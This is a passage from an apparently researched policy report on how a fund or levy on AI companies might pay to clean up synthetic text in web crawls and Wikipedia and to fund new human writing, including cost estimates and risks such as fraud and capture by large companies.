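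Data cleanup would be harder in both respects. Lawsuits over polluted training data would usually fail, so a fund could rarely recover its costs, and nobody has agreed on what a clean corpus is. Superfund also deals with particular places, and at many of them the dumping stopped long ago. A web cleanup would have to deal with pollution from many scattered sources while they were still adding more.

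### What could cleanup mean for data?

Cleanup could refer to at least five different jobs:

| Job | Known cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removing pages from the web or a crawl | No general figure | Copies remain elsewhere, and researchers lose evidence |
| Marking suspect pages in a crawl | About $400,000 per release with an open detector | Detectors miss text from newer models |
| Publishing shared filters | No published figure | Spammers can practise against them |
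| Repairing reference works | Mostly volunteers' unpaid time | Most of the web stays as it was |
| Retraining models | Too high for a small fund | The next crawl brings the problem back |

A fund has no right to delete other people's web pages, but it could pay an archive to drop them from its crawls. This would also destroy evidence, since DFRLab could count Pravda's articles in Common Crawl only because nobody had removed them.

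Crawl operators could keep every page and attach a score for how likely it is that a model wrote it. Each developer could then choose a cut-off, and those who wanted useful machine-written text could keep it.

The cost is small for an AI company but large for Common Crawl, which spent $1.3 million in 2024, according to Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation*, a summary of its tax filings. At the prices He and Govindan quote, checking one release of 2 billion pages with an open detector would cost nearly a third of that. Checking a release every month would cost $4.8 million a year, though Common Crawl could save money by skipping pages it had already checked. Checking one release with a commercial detector would cost about 100 times what Common Crawl spent in 2024.

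Common Crawl also depends heavily on a few supporters. The Elbaz Family Foundation gave $1.86 million of the $2.0 million in grants that Grantable lists for 2020 to 2024, although the list may omit corporate gifts. According to *Common Crawl Foundation*, a profile of the organisation, the archive holds more than 9 petabytes (9 million gigabytes) and is part of an Amazon sponsorship programme for open data. Common Crawl's own budget therefore probably excludes much of the storage cost. A levy raising $5 million a year would be trivial for the AI industry but would pay for several times Common Crawl's current work.

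In *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, Huang and Siddarth (2023) propose that AI companies jointly fund a consortium, which could build shared tools to detect synthetic text and select good data. They expect that the richest companies would otherwise develop the best tools.

The consortium would have to keep updating its filter as new models came out. If all developers used the same filter, its mistakes would affect every corpus. For example, if it misclassified medical notes as machine-written, every developer would lose those notes.

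**Repairing reference works.** Small-language editions of Wikipedia may need the most help. Huang and Siddarth point out that much of the Scots edition turned out to be wrong, and that bots had written most articles in the Cebuano edition, which serves a language of the Philippines. Researchers had trained models on such pages, believing they were good human writing, and this made the models worse. Noroozian and colleagues add that checking convincing machine-written text takes more time than small groups of volunteers have.

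There seem to be no published figures on how many hours Wikipedia's volunteers spend removing machine-written text. Software is unlikely to take over the work soon, since Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said in June 2026 that the site does not trust AI enough to let it edit articles directly (Kitson 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

Cleaning up a corpus doesn't change models already trained on it. But developers regularly train new models, so a fund would achieve more by improving the data for those models than by paying developers to retrain old ones.

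### What AI companies already pay Wikimedia

Some AI companies already pay the Wikimedia Foundation through its Wikimedia Enterprise service. The text is free to everyone, but paying customers get it faster, in a more convenient format and with guarantees of reliability. Wikimedia Enterprise took in $8.3 million in the year to June 2025, up from $3.4 million the year before, and made a profit of $3.9 million. It had 13 customers on its paid tier. In January 2026, the *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners, alongside Google and others.

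These payments cover data delivery and reduce the load that crawlers place on Wikimedia's public servers. They do not compensate for synthetic text, and they rise with a customer's use of Wikipedia, not with the harm its chatbot does there. They made up only 4% of the foundation's revenue.

More money would not necessarily produce more cleanup. *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that a British fundraising appeal in December 2026 drew complaints about the Wikimedia Foundation's $328 million in reserves, and that the foundation pointed to the costs of infrastructure, security and automated traffic. Wikipedia's editors are unpaid, so extra income does not directly give them more time. But it could pay for software that flags references to nonexistent books, or for staff to help the smallest editions.

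### A protected store of older text

A fund could also preserve text that is already fairly clean. Burden and colleagues compare such text to low-background steel. Steelmaking uses large amounts of air, which after 1945 carried traces of radioactive material from nuclear explosions into the metal. A radiation detector built from the new steel would pick up radiation from its own casing, so instrument makers looked for older steel, some of it from sunken ships.

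Steel is used up, however, whereas anyone can copy an archive of old text. Radiation in the air also fell after countries stopped testing nuclear weapons above ground, so modern steel is now good enough for most purposes, but the synthetic share of the web is still rising.

Huang and Siddarth instead compare the problem to one in radiocarbon dating. Nuclear tests and fossil fuels have changed the carbon in the air so much that the standard method cannot accurately date recent samples. They suggest that standard training methods may similarly stop working on newer web text. Under this comparison, better methods could still solve the problem, while the steel comparison mainly suggests stockpiling.

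Burden and colleagues propose a "data trustee", such as an international organisation, to run the store. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The trustee gathers whatever text from before 2022 still exists, including large private collections whose owners the law would oblige to share.
2. It keeps adding newer material that it can verify as human-made.
3. Developers who show a need, especially new companies, train on the data. For sensitive data, they could use federated learning, in which training takes place where the data is stored and the developer never receives a copy.
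4. Each use for training earns a royalty for a global fund. Fees could depend on how important the data is to the commercial product, and non-commercial research could be free.
5. The fund pays for upkeep and could pass some of the money to the main contributors.

Burden and colleagues suggest that text from 2024 may also be clean enough. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report imply that roughly 11% of web pages with enough text to test contained synthetic text at the start of 2025. Some of this text came from older models and may be easier to detect, as Burden and colleagues hope. But a store that accepted everything from 2024 would still contain a lot of synthetic text.

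The royalty scheme borrows from treaties on genetic resources. Under the Nagoya Protocol, a company that wants to study a country's plants or microbes generally agrees terms with that country, including a share of any benefits. The international treaty on crop plants uses a common pool instead. Breeders can take seeds from the pool on standard terms, and those who sell a new variety but restrict others from breeding with it must pay part of their sales into a shared fund.

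The crop treaty is the closer model, because nobody could negotiate with every author on the web. But payments into such a fund can be slow and uncertain. Breeding takes years, many varieties never trigger a payment, and the treaty's fund depended mainly on governments in its early years.

A data trustee would also have trouble charging for old web data, because developers can already download Common Crawl's old snapshots for free. Developers would pay only for material they could not get elsewhere. Much of that material belongs to companies that ran email, messaging or photo services before 2022, so the data most likely to earn royalties is also the most private.

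Burden and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Unlike old steel at the bottom of the sea, a huge central archive could expose millions of people's private information if someone broke into it. An attacker could also contaminate the archive, which every developer would trust. The trustee would have to remain honest, well funded and politically independent for decades.

The trustee could reduce some of these risks by keeping copies in several countries and publishing a hash of each file, so that anyone could detect later changes. But a hash cannot show that a document was already false when the trustee accepted it.

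Old text also becomes less useful every year as its advice on medicines, tax or software goes out of date. Step 2 is therefore the most important part of the proposal in the long run. It is also the hardest, because the trustee has to find new work and confirm that people made it.

### A levy to pay for new human work

Several proposals would raise money from AI companies, but they differ in what triggers a payment and how the money is spent.

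Paul Keller's essay *AI, the Commons, and the limits of copyright* (Open Future, 2023) proposes a levy on any commercial use of generative AI trained on large amounts of public content. Keller argues against distributing the money through copyright licences because most of it would go to professional creators. Much of the commons comes from volunteers, or from people who were never much motivated by copyright.

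| Proposal | What triggers payment | What the money would support |
|---|---|---|
| Burden and colleagues | Training on the trustee's data | Upkeep and the main contributors |
| Open Future | Commercial use of a model trained on public content | The digital commons, or causes such as climate adaptation |
| Huang and Siddarth | Membership of a consortium, with taxes as a fallback | Monitoring, audits and shared tools |

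Open Future's levy has the widest base, since developers could not avoid it by using free data. But its spending rule is loose enough to allow funding for climate adaptation, which might do a great deal of good without adding anything to the data commons.

Huang and Siddarth raise practical questions about any such tax. A government would have to decide whether to charge the company that trains a model or the one that builds a product on it, and whether to exempt small firms. A national tax would also cover only part of a worldwide problem. Noroozian and colleagues add that the commons has no single owner to receive the money.

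A levy does not depend on training being illegal. The Wikimedia Foundation itself argued in a US court brief that training on copied pages is fair use, but that chatbots fetching pages to answer questions must follow the pages' licences, according to *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026). A government could accept that view and still tax AI companies to support a resource they rely on.

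### How large would the levy have to be?

A rough calculation is possible with one published budget. The Wikimedia Foundation lists $85.8 million in its US tax filing for technology, which includes the servers and electricity that run Wikipedia. For the levy base, take the annual revenue of one company, OpenAI, which leaked accounts put at $13 billion, as reported by Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI's financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses*. The rate needed to cover the whole technology budget is

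$$\frac{\$85.8\text{ million}}{\$13{,}000\text{ million}} \approx 0.66\%$$

A levy on several companies could be lower. It would have to apply to revenue, because OpenAI lost $21 billion and a levy on its profits would have raised nothing.

A 1% levy would raise $130 million, leaving about $44 million after the technology budget. If a well-researched 1,000-word article costs $500, an invented but plausible price, the $44 million would buy about 88,000 articles a year.

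The articles would contain about 118 million tokens, which is a large addition to a small-language encyclopedia but only 0.0008% of the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3. A fund of this size could not offset the volume of synthetic text. It would do better to pay for what the web lacks, such as medical advice in languages with few written pages, or reliable reporting on topics where a search finds only propaganda.

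Forecasts for a new levy can also be badly wrong. If receipts were half the forecast, as Superfund's were in 2024, the fund would have $65 million, which would not cover even the technology budget.

### Could the money make things worse?

Companies might treat the levy as permission to pollute. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a similar effect at day-care centres in Israel. When the centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as a service they could buy. AI companies may respond differently from parents. The more basic problem is that a flat levy on revenue gives providers no reason to improve, because one that carefully marks its text pays the same as one that does not.

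The government could discount the levy for providers whose marks survive ordinary editing, as checked by the audits described earlier. It should also make clear that paying the levy does not protect providers from consumer law or lawsuits. Similarly, under Superfund, a company that pays the chemical tax is still liable for its own sites.

Large AI companies might also gain control of a fund that depends on their money. They could favour filters that suit their own data, or set access fees that new competitors cannot afford. Either would add to the advantage they already have from their older archives. Huang and Siddarth therefore say that AI companies should not be the only ones setting a consortium's standards.

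A limit on each source of income would help too. The Wikimedia Foundation caps revenue from its Enterprise service at 30% of its total revenue, so that most of its money still comes from small donations. A compulsory levy gives companies less influence than voluntary gifts because companies cannot threaten to stop paying, though they can still lobby to reduce the levy. In February 2026, Republicans in Congress introduced a bill to cut Superfund's petroleum tax.

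Fraud is the hardest problem for a fund that buys human writing. An article that sells for $500 costs about 1.3 cents to generate at the GPT-5 price used earlier, so sellers would have a strong incentive to pass off machine text as human. Certification would catch some of this fraud, mainly among organisations with records and a reputation to protect.

The fund could avoid much of the problem by paying for research instead of finished pages. It could pay a local newspaper to employ a reporter who attends council meetings, or a university to record speakers of a rare language. Auditors could check 50 such employers far more easily than 88,000 articles. The reporter might still use a chatbot to write up the meeting, but the article would contain facts that were not already in any model's training data.
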